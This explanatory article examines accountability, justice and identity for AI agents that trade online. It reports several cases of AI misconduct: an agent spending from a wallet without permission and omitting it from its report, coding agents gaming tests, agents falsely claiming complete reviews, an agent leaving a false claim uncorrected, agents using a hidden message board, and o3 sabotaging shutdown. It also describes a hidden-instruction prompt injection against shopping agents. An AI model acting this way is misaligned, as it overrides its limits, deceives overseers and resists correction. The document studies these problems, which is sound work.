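# Accountability and Justice Among AI Agents

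## What accountability means and why it is asked of AI agents

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by acting in the world or online. Such agents now buy, sell, negotiate and work alongside one another, and some of these dealings go wrong. Research on accountability and justice among AI agents concerns who should answer for the wrong, to whom, and under which rules. It draws on law, political science, philosophy and the branch of computer science that deals with several programs acting in a shared setting.

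Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to get a product catalogue translated into Spanish by morning. At 3 a.m. the agent pays $40 to a second agent that sells translations, but no translation arrives. The shop owner and the person who set up the selling agent are both asleep. Each is a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The selling agent may be one of several hundred instances, or running copies, of the same model, and the instance that took the money may have shut down by morning. The shop owner clearly has a complaint, but it is less clear whether it is against the instance, the company that trained the model, or the person who set up the selling agent.

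### What accountability requires

Political scientists use the word "accountability" fairly precisely. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article about European Union institutions, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or a journalist. It doesn't have to be the body that gave the actor its task. Officials, for example, answer to courts that didn't appoint them.

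Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes possible sanctions in the definition, arguing that without them an actor is only volunteering information. He requires only that sanctions be possible, so a forum that hears a good explanation and imposes nothing has still held the actor to account.

Under this definition, transparency is not enough for accountability, because it does not oblige anyone to check what an actor did or oblige the actor to explain it. For example, AI agents often make payments over public blockchains. If the $40 was paid that way, anyone can look up the payment and the address that received it, but nobody has to explain what happened to the translation.

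An agent's own explanation can also leave out what matters. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI research model was updating a crypto trading app and could not get the free tokens it needed for a test. It paid the fees from a funded wallet it had no permission to use, as Grigera Naón reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (2026). The tokens had little real-world value. The agent then left the spending out of its report, according to Ofonagoro's *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (2026). OpenAI later disclosed the episode, so the public got its explanation from the company rather than the agent.

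### The agent or its owner

When an owner is held to account for an agent's conduct, the owner explains, a court judges, and the owner pays, as a dog's owner does when the dog bites someone. Holding the agent itself to account would mean that the program gives reasons for what it did, a forum assesses them, and the program faces a consequence that changes what it can do or will do next. A fine may not achieve this, because the owner pays it if the agent has no money of its own. Shutting the agent out of a marketplace comes closer, provided the same program cannot return under a new account.

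The main reason to consider the agent at all is that its owner is often hard to reach. Much of the evidence comes from x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for an online service as part of requesting it. The server replies with a price, the program sends back a signed authorisation, and a go-between called a facilitator checks it and records the payment on a blockchain. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain intelligence firm TRM Labs, notes that no person approves the payment at any step. Public registries let people declare that an agent's address is theirs, but the declaration is voluntary, nobody verifies it, and most participants do not make one. Small payments are a further obstacle, since few people would sue over $40 and nobody would sue over eight cents.

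One can reply that these are arguments for better registration. If every agent could be traced to a person with money at stake, that person would choose and supervise it more carefully, whereas calling machines accountable might give owners an excuse. This seems right wherever an owner exists, can be found and has something to lose. Registration helps less with an ownerless agent, one that keeps running with no owner or with none who can be found, and even less with harm that no owner could have foreseen. A marketplace could also use both approaches, suspending the selling agent at 3.20 in the morning and dealing with the owner's debt during office hours.

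### How much agents already trade

*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports the best-known count of agents' payments, made by the analytics firm Chainalysis. It covers x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that the crypto exchange Coinbase incubated. In mid-2025 the running total was only about 1,500. It had passed 138 million by the third quarter of 2026, and more than 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents. Typically a developer loads an agent's wallet with stablecoins, digital tokens that track the dollar, and the agent spends them without asking.

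The figure likely includes much activity that isn't from AI agents, because a simple scheduled script leaves the same trace on a blockchain. Hodge began with $52.7 million of x402 payments made on three blockchains since May 2025, then removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Of the remaining $25.6 million, between 0.6% and 7.5% appeared to come from agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million. The real share may be higher, because the tests identify agents by variation in their spending and would miss one that repeatedly buys the same service. x402 carries a great many payments, but so far little of the money can be attributed to agents.

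There is firmer evidence that agents can strike real bargains. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave each of 69 employees an agent with $100 to spend and let the agents trade the employees' belongings for a week. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) records 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The agents found buyers, made offers and settled prices in ordinary language, and no person approved the deals. The employees then exchanged the goods in person, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. By October 2026 the general public was also using agents to buy things. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes the sudden popularity of personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, and a Mastercard service that lets them pay retailers and parking tickets.

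Theoretical work on the accountability of AI agents is much older than trade among them. Lawrence Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) asked whether an AI could become a legal person, a question he then called "only theoretical". Legal persons, as Chopra and White explain, can typically sue, be sued and hold property in their own names. One of Solum's thought experiments, retold in *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning*, concerned what the law might require before an AI could serve as an independent trustee. Computer scientists treated the matter as a design problem. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) traces this approach to Rosenschein and Zlotkin's *Rules of Encounter* (1994), which focused on designing the rules of automated negotiation rather than the negotiating programs. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev,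 Franklin and colleagues warned that a vast economy of agents was on course to arise by accident, with few barriers between it and the human economy. Coinbase had introduced the x402 payment protocol a few months earlier. By July 2026 the protocol had a foundation with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard and Google.

### When a network becomes a community

Programs must do more than interact to form a community. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) starts its definition with individualized objectives, meaning that each agent pursues its own interests or its user's, and could continue to do so against the wishes of other agents or the platform. A hundred trading agents that all seek profit meet this requirement because each seeks its own profit. Planning, coding and reviewing agents that build one piece of software together do not, since they exist only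 for the shared job.

The definition also requires rules and governance, which settle what agents may do, what information they can see, how conflicts are decided and what follows a violation. Agents that roam the open internet, each serving its user and meeting others through improvised channels, have no such structure, so they do not form a society, however often they interact. OpenAI's agents are a borderline case. Fortune (2026) reports that independent researchers found these agents had spent about two months using a largely dormant German programming wiki as a private message board. The board gave them a place to meet, but to be a society in this sense they would also need rules about what they may post and some way to settle disputes over those rules.

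Lee and colleagues also require that the agents be autonomous and that a large population of them be in sustained contact. The autonomy condition excludes older trading programs that execute a fixed strategy. If such programs form a society at all, it is a society of the firms that run them. The size condition suits sociology better than justice, because two agents and an arbitrator whom both must obey already form an accountability relationship in Bovens's sense, and adding more agents does not improve it.

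The definition also doesn't specify who writes the rules, so a marketplace whose owner dictates every term would satisfy it. Researchers have begun to test a more demanding idea, in which small groups of agents make their own rules and hold their members to them. Lee and colleagues think no existing system fully meets even their four conditions.

### Who wronged whom

In the case of the missing translation, one agent took another's payment and did not deliver. Human institutions are least useful in such disputes between programs, because the sums are small, the events take seconds and no person may be watching.

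In a program-against-person case, an agent harms a person or an organisation, for instance by spending from a wallet without its owner's consent. Courts already know how to hear the victim's case, but they may have no defendant if nobody can trace the agent to an owner.

Online shopping can give rise to a dispute between a person and an AI agent. Lee and colleagues describe a seller who hides an instruction in a product description, telling any agent that reads it that it must buy the product. The seller has tricked the agent, but the shopper bears the loss, so the shopper can complain whether or not a program can itself be wronged. That harder question arises only if the agent has something of its own to lose.

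### Three senses of justice

Justice is broader than accountability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* entry, the most plausible core definition comes from Justinian's sixth-century code of Roman law: "the constant and perpetual will to render to each his due". What is due depends on the kind of justice at issue.

Corrective justice repairs a wrong. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Bill steals Alice's computer and must return it or make good the loss, so that Alice ends up where she would have been without the theft. The duty is Bill's in particular, and giving Alice a spare computer taken from the undeservedly rich Charles would not fulfill it. This is a difficulty for AI agents, because when the selling agent's owner refunds the $40, the wrongdoer has made repair only if the owner counts as the wrongdoer or properly answers for the program.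 The encyclopedia also notes that philosophers disagree about whether the duty to compensate requires intent or negligence, or merely that one party caused the other's loss. The causal standard is far easier to apply to programs, because people can use a log to trace a loss to an agent's action, while carelessness in a program is hard even to define.

Retributive justice means punishing a wrongdoer because they deserve it. It would require a penalty on top of the refund, and it assumes that the selling agent can deserve punishment. Deterrence means preventing wrongs by making the expected penalty larger than the expected gain. It can justify the same penalty without that assumption, as long as the agent or its owner would change its behavior in response to a likely penalty.

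Distributive justice concerns whether several claimants get fair shares by some standard, such as equality, need or desert, and it can be in question even when nobody has broken a rule. In trial versions of its staff market, Anthropic randomly assigned each person a stronger or a weaker model to represent them. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger model selling and $38 with the weaker. Yet people rated both models' deals as almost equally fair. Such a gap can open without anyone cheating, so there may be nothing to repair or punish, and people who do not notice a disadvantage will not complain about it.

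### The parts of a justice system

Suppose the shop owner's agent files a complaint about the translation before anyone wakes. For the complaint to have any effect, both agents must belong to a body whose decisions bind them. That body must be able to identify which agent took the money and tell whether a program that appears tomorrow is the same one. It needs rules that make payment without delivery a breach, and perhaps also rules for dividing what the members share. It needs evidence of the offer, the payment and anything sent, in a form that neither side could have altered. Someone must hear the seller's side before reaching a judgment, since the translation may have been lost in transit. Finally, the body needs sanctions, which are penalties imposed on an agent because it broke a rule.

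The order matters because an early failure undermines everything after it. Even a perfect judgment is useless if the penalty falls on the wrong instance, and good evidence is of little use if no rule covers the act. *Governance by Design* (2026), a plan for agent societies that span the internet, includes most of these parts. It provides for a machine-readable constitution, a procedure for amending it, and a judicial body that interprets the rules, hears appeals and keeps a register of precedents. It includes appeals because an agent sanctioned by mistake would otherwise have no recourse.

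Tomašev and colleagues put more weight on identity and sanctions. In their scheme, each agent could have a lasting digital identifier and collect signed credentials, such as a marketplace's confirmation that it had completed earlier sales. Regulators could revoke the credentials of an agent that broke the rules, or expel it from the network. Agents with temporary tasks could use disposable identifiers, which anyone can generate without registering. A seller that took $40 under a disposable identifier could drop it and start again under another. To enforce its penalties, a marketplace would therefore have to refuse such sellers or ask them for a deposit first.

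## Whether a machine can be a member that answers to others

A deposit gives a marketplace something to take from a bad seller. Accountability in Bovens's sense also requires an actor that can explain its conduct, and it is not obvious that a program can. Suppose the selling agent comes back online, apologizes to the shop owner for the missing translation, admits the fault and promises to do better. An hour later it takes $40 from another customer and again delivers nothing. A person who did this would be a bad member of the community. The agent may be a bad member too, or it may not be a member at all, depending on what membership requires.

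*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment close to this case. Pairs of agents played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do worse if both defect. In the standard version, two cooperators took 2 penalty points each and two defectors took 6 each, while a lone defector took none and the other player took 10. The researchers told each agent how the last round had ended, let it apologise, and then asked for its next move. In one version, an apologising agent could also take over some of the other player's penalty points as compensation.

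After rounds in which both players had defected, Mistral Large 3 apologised and paid compensation in all 30 trials, then defected again in 21 of them. Other models cooperated more often after apologising. When compensation was not on offer, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always cooperated after apologising for their own defection. Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated 73% of the time after apologising for exploiting the other player, and 41% of the time when it had not apologised. The setting was artificial, though. Each model played only against a copy of itself, and the points could not be exchanged for anything. The researchers also told the models how the last round had gone, so the models were apologising for moves they had never made.

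### What membership might require

An agent that answers to others would have to understand a demand for an explanation, give a true one, recognise the other party's authority to ask, have something to lose, and last long enough to reply.

Current models mostly understand such demands. In the apology experiment, GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely when the other player had exploited them. But Mistral regularly apologised for rounds in which it was the victim, and Claude once proposed that both players "cooperate" by choosing the option that meant defection. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) provides further evidence. Coding agents were given 20 small tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. Many agents cheated, usually by writing code to fit the bad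 test. After a short instruction was added saying that the specification took priority and that reporting the conflict was acceptable, no agent cheated in any of 280 runs. The agents could evidently follow the rule once it was stated. The original instructions had given them conflicting aims, partly by saying that a task counted as done when all tests passed.

Recognising authority is harder to identify, because it differs from giving way to pressure. The customer who paid $40 is entitled to ask where the translation is, and a passer-by is not. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to dispute the answers of 14 models with stock challenges such as "That's completely false." A third of the 32,340 replies contained an apology, and in 59% of those the model kept its original claim. Doing so may be right when the claim is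 correct, but the result suggests that models often apologise out of something like politeness, without conceding that the other party has a point. By contrast, one small DeepSeek model abandoned its claim in 40% of replies.

An agent may also be honest only with its principal. In one episode in *Trilemma* (2026), an agent representing an employee, Alice, told a shared channel that she had never done a staged software rollout, the opposite of what Alice had said. The agent noticed the error in its next step and considered a public correction, but left the false claim standing because it was useful. It was fully candid with Alice. Another participant later repeated the claim as a reason the task did not suit her. One episode cannot show how common this is, but a community of agents depends on its members owing the truth to one another as well as to their principals.

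Most agents own nothing, so they have little to lose. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, suggest requiring an agent to hold registered capital or insurance. Their model is the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave's business dealings and that capped the owner's liability. Such a fund would guarantee that a customer could collect, but it would influence the agent only if the agent acted to protect the fund.

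The last requirement, persistence, can be met partly by keeping records. The agents in the apology experiment did not remember apologising. The researchers wrote the history, including the apology, into a fresh prompt before asking for the next move. Given such a record, a new instance of the selling agent could answer for last night's instance, much as a new manager answers for a predecessor by reading the file. It could report what happened, but it would have to reconstruct why.

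### Agents that give and demand accounts

Most work on accountable AI concerns systems that people can inspect and control. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) propose the more ambitious goal of agents that take part in accountability by giving and demanding accounts. The process begins when one party notices a failure and works out who was responsible. It then follows Bovens's sequence of explanation, questioning and judgment. Afterward, the party that demanded the account may require a correction or compensation, impose a sanction, or change a rule to prevent a recurrence.

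Their example is a team of robots in an earthquake zone. A delivery robot arrives hours late, with medical consequences for the people waiting, and the human operator asks why. The robot explains that it changed its route to let a rescue robot through and then met an obstacle that was not on its map. The operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. A rule allowed such requests only when the map was at least a day old, and this map was two hours old. The operator cuts the limit to one hour for every robot and orders more mapping flights, postponing drone maintenance to make time for them. A few days later several drones break down, and the operator's supervisor calls the operator to account for not consulting a technician.

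To take part in this, an agent has to prepare before anything goes wrong. It must record the state of the world at each decision, the options it considered and the results, without exposing its other clients' affairs. It must also be able to summarize that record for whoever is asking, and answer questions about why it acted and what it would have done in other circumstances. The agent that asks needs a standard of adequate performance. For example, a passenger who was told that a taxi ride would take 20 to 30 minutes cannot reasonably complain if it takes 25. The asking agent also has to distinguish bad luck from bad practice and decide whether an inquiry is worth the trouble, which is rarely the case for a payment of eight cents. It should use remedies sparingly, because adding a new rule after every failure burdens agents that never failed.

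Cranefield and Oren present nearly all of this as open research. One difficulty, explaining why an agent acted as it did, is especially serious for agents built on language models. The delivery robot could look up and quote the written rule that was its reason, but a language model stores no list of reasons to consult. A log could show that the selling agent took the payment and never started a translation, but not why.

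### Whether the accounts are true

Agents' reports of what they did are often false, but people can check them. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, then used logs to see which files each agent had looked at. They counted a file if the agent had seen even one distinctive line of it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent skipped at least one file, and 80.4% of those incomplete reviews misled the reader by claiming to be complete or not mentioning the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had looked at every file. The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding, so these rates probably overstate the problem in simpler work. Their method is still useful because it exposes false reports without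 requiring anyone to guess the agent's motive.

Ozer and Nti found that in 97% of 467 cheating runs, the agent recognised in its reasoning that the test and the specification conflicted, but only 30% of the final reports explained the conflict clearly. Kimi K3 explained it in 70 of its 83 cheating runs and Gemini 3.6 Flash in none of 120, while two Claude models never cheated and reported the faulty test in 238 of 240 runs. Language models therefore do not all inherently stay silent about their own misconduct.

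Reasons are much harder to check than actions. An explanation is plausible if it persuades people and faithful if it reflects what produced the behavior. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, nobody can observe a model's decision-making directly, so researchers have to rely on indirect tests that sometimes disagree.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, devised a test based on prediction. If a model's explanation is faithful, someone who reads it should be better at guessing what the model will do in a similar case. They had a model answer a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain its answer. A second model then predicted the first one's answer about a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of avoidable errors that the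 explanation removes:

(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations scored about two to four points higher than those other models wrote for it, which suggests that models have slight access to their own workings.

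These results are better than invented explanations would produce, but they would worry a court. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. The average score was 43% on questions about diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas, which are closer to what a forum would ask about. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the four men.

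*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit models' explanations of themselves, partly because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues had estimated how much this randomness limits scores for two models. A perfect predictor would have scored 78% on one and 91% on the other, but the actual scores were about 35%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall. A bigger limitation is that the models in these tests had no reason to mislead anyone, while a seller that has kept somebody's $40 does have one.

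### Claims between persons

Philosophers disagree about how much of this matters. P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) begins with attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, which are responses to the good or ill will people show one another. People withhold some of these attitudes from anyone they cannot regard as fully responsible, such as a child or an addict (The Open University's summary gives these examples). They instead take what Strawson calls the objective attitude and see the other as someone to be "managed or handled or cured or trained".

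Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) turns this into a theory of accountability. Suppose one passenger is standing on another's foot. The second can say that it hurts, which gives anyone a reason to help, or demand that the first move. The demand presupposes that the speaker has the authority to make it and that the listener can recognise that authority and make the same demand of himself. For Darwall, the good effects of blaming someone are the wrong kind of reason to hold that person responsible.

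On this view, the selling agent's apology does not settle whether resentment is appropriate. It is appropriate if the agent understood the customer's claim and disregarded it. If the agent merely produced the words that usually follow a complaint, there is nobody to resent, and the marketplace should have it repaired or removed. The theory provides no clear way to tell which happened. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, whose account of the essay Strawson warmly endorsed, tried to define the reactive attitudes more precisely and admitted that he had failed. Cranefield and Oren mention a related view that does not rely on resentment, in which an agent is responsible for whatever is connected to its capacity to evaluate reasons. Mayne's experiments are more directly relevant to this view, since an explanation that helps predict behavior is some evidence of such a connection, though weak evidence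 where morality is concerned.

### A bundle that a community confers

Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a community confers on something because it is useful to do so, and they would drop the search for the agent's true nature. They compare personhood to property, which communities routinely split up, for instance by giving someone the right to use land but not to sell it. A community could divide personhood in the same way, making an AI agent able to sign contracts and subject to sanctions without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that the river was conscious, and maritime law allows lawsuits against a ship itself. The agent would still need what Leibo and colleagues call an address, a stable name through which others can reach it and impose consequences.

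A marketplace that took this approach could ignore whether the apology was sincere. It could give the selling agent a duty to refund, deny it the right to hold a customer's money before delivery, and cancel its registration if it offended again. This seems sensible, but a bundle may be more useful to some people than to others. One that limits what the agent can owe may suit its owner far better than its customers. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that power will influence which bundles communities adopt.

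### Responding to incentives

On a less demanding view, the agent only has to behave differently when the consequences change. Leibo and colleagues cite an argument by Salib and Goldstein (2024) that sanctions can deter AIs that own property, just as they deter companies, while AIs without property have nothing to lose. The agent does not have to be truthful or recognise anyone's authority. The selling agent qualifies if a large enough penalty would make it deliver the translations, regardless of its apology.

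By this standard, some current models would qualify and others might not. In half of their coding runs, Ozer and Nti told the agents that a human auditor would review every change. This notice cut Kimi's cheating from 57 of 60 runs to 26, and GPT-5.6's from 97% to 75%. DeepSeek and Qwen changed little, and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time with or without the notice. The planned test pooled five models and found no effect that survived statistical correction, so these comparisons between models are exploratory.

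The models' earlier statements were a poor guide to their behavior. When asked to imagine having human impulses, GPT-5.6 refused every shortcut and gave moral reasons for 88 of 100 refusals, never mentioning the risk of getting caught. It then cheated in 86% of the coding tasks, and less often when it expected an auditor. DeepSeek and Qwen had more often cited the risk of getting caught or of harm to their own standing, yet expecting an auditor changed their behavior little. Someone who cares only about incentives can ignore this mismatch and watch what agents do, but then accountability becomes indistinguishable from control. Dogs also respond to penalties, but Bovens's definition of accountability requires an explanation that a forum can question.

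McGeer (2014) reads Strawson as a consequentialist, someone who justifies a practice by its results. If that is right, Strawson is closer to the incentive view than Darwall allows. Blame would then be worth practicing partly because it shapes conduct, and it would be fair to ask whether it shapes the conduct of machines.

### The sceptics

Sceptics think that machines are the wrong place to look for responsibility. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in "Robots Should Be Slaves" (2010) that robots should bear neither legal nor moral responsibility, because people own them and determine what they do. If she is right, accepting a program's apology would be a harmful mistake, because the complaint would end with the agent and the person who left it running would not be held responsible.

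This argument is persuasive about the repeat offender. After the first complaint, somebody could have fixed the selling agent or switched it off, so the second customer's grievance is mainly against that person. Like the case for better registration, the argument is weaker for ownerless agents and for harm that nobody could have foreseen. A sceptic can answer that the law should forbid running an agent without a reachable owner. Leibo and colleagues doubt that such a rule would be enough, because some owners die while their agents keep running and others hide behind shell companies.

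Bryson and Leibo's group agree that a community chooses a machine's status rather than discovering it, and Leibo's group cites Bryson in support of this claim. They differ over which choice would work out better.

### Disagreements of fact and of meaning

That dispute is largely factual. It depends on how many agents have no reachable owner, and on whether owners grow careless when a marketplace punishes their agents instead of them. A marketplace could study the second question by settling some complaints from agents' deposits and pursuing owners over the rest, then comparing how often sellers in each group reoffend. Whether models' explanations reflect their reasons and whether penalties change their conduct are also factual questions, and the answers already differ between models.

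Evidence would not settle other disagreements. A selling agent might always tell the truth about its failures, refund customers at once and never repeat a fault. Those who care about incentives would call it accountable, and Leibo and colleagues would see good reason to give it duties. Darwall could still deny that it answers to its customers unless it recognises their authority, and Bryson could say that its owner had built a good tool. Since they would all agree about how the agent behaves, their disagreement is about what "accountable" means. Bovens's definition is relatively permissive because it does not require that anyone be able to resent the actor.

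## Identifying the agent that acted

Before anyone can hold an agent to account, someone has to work out which agent acted. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib illustrate the difficulty in *How to Count AIs* (2026) with an invented case set in 2030, in which a householder with slow internet taps "Yes" when the Claude app offers to fix it. The assistant spawns seventeen copies of itself. Some test the connection, and others consult an analysis service that runs on another company's model, GPT-7. A cluster of small, cheap Qwen agents examines the router and looks for nearby access points, while the household's Alexa coordinates. Twenty minutes later, Alexa announces that the connection can improve by 60%.

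Three months later, two FBI agents knock on the door. The home network has been running through other people's access points, including a defense contractor's, which is a felony. The assistant finds that the Qwen agents had consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service, and that something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had approved a route. MeshBoost claims that its AIs only relay what users provide. The Qwen agents shut down months ago, and nobody admits to running build 3847.20b.

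### Four ways to count the actors

The number of suspects depends on what counts as one agent.

| Unit | Actors in the story | Who bears the sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude, GPT-7, Qwen and whatever MeshBoost runs | Every copy of Claude, including those working for strangers |
| Instance | Eighteen Claudes, plus all the GPT-7, Qwen, Alexa and MeshBoost programs | Build 3847.20b alone, if it is still running |
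| Shared goal | One, if every program sought only a faster connection; more, if some had another aim | Every program that shared the wrongdoer's aim |
| Controlling account | At least two, the householder's and MeshBoost's | Whoever controlled build 3847.20b |

Identifying the agent by its model would mostly punish bystanders, including Alexa, which in the story runs on a version of Claude. Identifying it by instance is more precise but usually comes too late. Identifying it by account leads to somebody who is still there, though perhaps the wrong person, since the mystery build seems to have taken prompts from both Alexa and MeshBoost. If the account is the householder's, the penalty falls on someone who tapped "Yes" and then left the room.

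To deter AI programs themselves, the law has to count them by their goals. Arbel and colleagues explain why with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, this has no effect on Betty's conduct. If both twins are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's wrongs and give Betty her savings before a court can take them, so only a penalty on both will work. A court that wanted to deter copies of an AI model would need to know whether each copy cares only about its own success or is content as long as one of them succeeds.

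A little evidence suggests that some models may treat a surviving copy as a partial substitute for themselves. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often after the researchers told them that the machine held their only copy.

Nobody can generally observe an agent's goals directly, and two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals. Agents from different companies may work together so closely that they act as one. Someone can copy an agent's model alone, the model with its instructions, or both with the whole conversation so far, and each choice may produce different goals. An agent that runs for years may have its model, instructions and memories replaced one at a time until nothing of the original remains.

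### Thin and thick identity

Counting agents by account and counting them by goal serve different purposes, and Arbel and colleagues name a kind of identity for each. Thin identity links an AI's action to the human or organisation behind it. Courts need this link to decide whether a person was careless or malicious, and regulators need it to check that whoever runs a medical or financial agent has a license. Banks already verify their customers in a similar way to prevent money laundering. The main obstacle is concealment. Anyone who runs agents risks liability for them, so even honest operators have some reason to want their agents to be hard to trace.

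Thick identity distinguishes an AI agent from others as a lasting unit with its own goals, so that sanctions can apply to the agent that misbehaved. The argument for having thick identity as well as thin identity is an analogy with employment. If a Wal-Mart employee murders people, the law may hold Wal-Mart liable for poor supervision, but it would be perverse if the law could never punish the employee, who knew the plan and could easily have stopped. An agent's owner is often in the company's position, because checking every decision would defeat the purpose of having an agent. The analogy is weaker where the owner can cheaply retrain or replace the program, which no employer can do to an employee. In those cases, thin identity may be enough.

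### Names, keys and family trees

Build 3847.20b had an agent ID, but an ID on its own is only a name. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that a useful identity would link an agent to its operator, the address where others reach it, its model version, its authority over a wallet, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past behavior.

A public registry lists each agent's ID, its owner and a public key, which is a long number that matches a private key held by the agent. The agent signs each message with its private key, and anyone can use the public key to check the signature. This check exposes an impostor who has the ID but not the private key. However, anyone who holds the private key can sign, so a valid signature does not show that the same program is using the key today as yesterday.

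Signed credentials can show an agent's permissions as well as its operator. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, recommends three checks before a service does what an agent asks. The service verifies the operator's signature, confirms that the customer's permission covers this exact action and has not expired, and then applies its own limits, such as a spending cap. Some agents sign their traffic, but others work inside a customer's browser and look like the customer. The service's own limits matter most in those cases, because it has nothing to verify.

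The last tool is a record of which agent created which. When an agent spawns a copy, it can issue the copy a credential signed with its own, and the copy can do the same for its helpers. An investigator who finds the last signature can follow the chain back to the first key, even if every program along the way has shut down. This is the least finished part, and *AI Identity* (2026) found no technical standard that covers delegation from beginning to end. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that the problem came up repeatedly at a recent San Francisco meeting of the Internet's main standards body, and that engineers have worked on delegation and accountability for decades.

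Even a complete chain would leave a legal gap. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) observe in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly gave it the authority. They propose a registry that links every AI system to an identified legal person.

### Schemes in 2026

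The largest open registry follows ERC-8004, a proposed standard that launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and on the BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains a few days later. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 173,473 registrations by mid-May. Few represented working agents. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. Bulk transactions had created almost half of the identities on Ethereum. Nobody has to show who controls an agent's address, so the registry does not reliably provide even thin identity.

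Governments have focused on linking agents to people. In June 2026 Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, announced personal ID numbers for AI assistants. *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (Stan, 2026) explains that an agent usually has to log in as its user, which gives it all of the user's access. A separate number would let the state limit and trace what the agent does. By October the government had narrowed the plan to one agent per individual, leaving out companies. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital state, sent 11 pages of objections. Its development manager argued that registration would not make an agent secure without strong authentication and a way to sign. No ministry had approved the draft by the deadline. The minister in charge said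 the codes would not give agents identities of their own, so the plan provides only thin identity.

China released a national standard for connecting agents in the same month as Estonia's announcement. One of its seven parts covers identity codes, and the standard aims to create a single identity system for all agents, according to *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026). The United States has no federal law on AI identity. Its government has no unified system for identifying agents across agencies, as the intelligence official Doug Cossa acknowledged in *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026). For companies, the foundation behind the international legal entity identifier, a registration number for organisations, proposes a verifiable version as a basis for agents' payments, as McConvey (2026) describes in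 *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*.

### Starting again under a new name

A seller that takes a new name to escape a bad record is doing what *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) calls whitewashing. The paper distinguishes this from a Sybil attack, in which one party runs many identities at once, for instance to praise itself. Both are easy where an identity is only a cryptographic key.

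Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model the seller's choice. In each period it can serve its customers honestly, or take what they have entrusted to it and restart with a damaged reputation or a new name. Let *v* be the value of the business that its reputation attracts. For each dollar of that business, it earns a fee *f* if honest, could steal *t*, and would forfeit a stake *s* if caught. Restarting costs *r*. Leaving aside the cost of doing the work and of tying up the stake, cheating pays better in the current period when

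(*t* − *f* − *s*) × *v* > *r*

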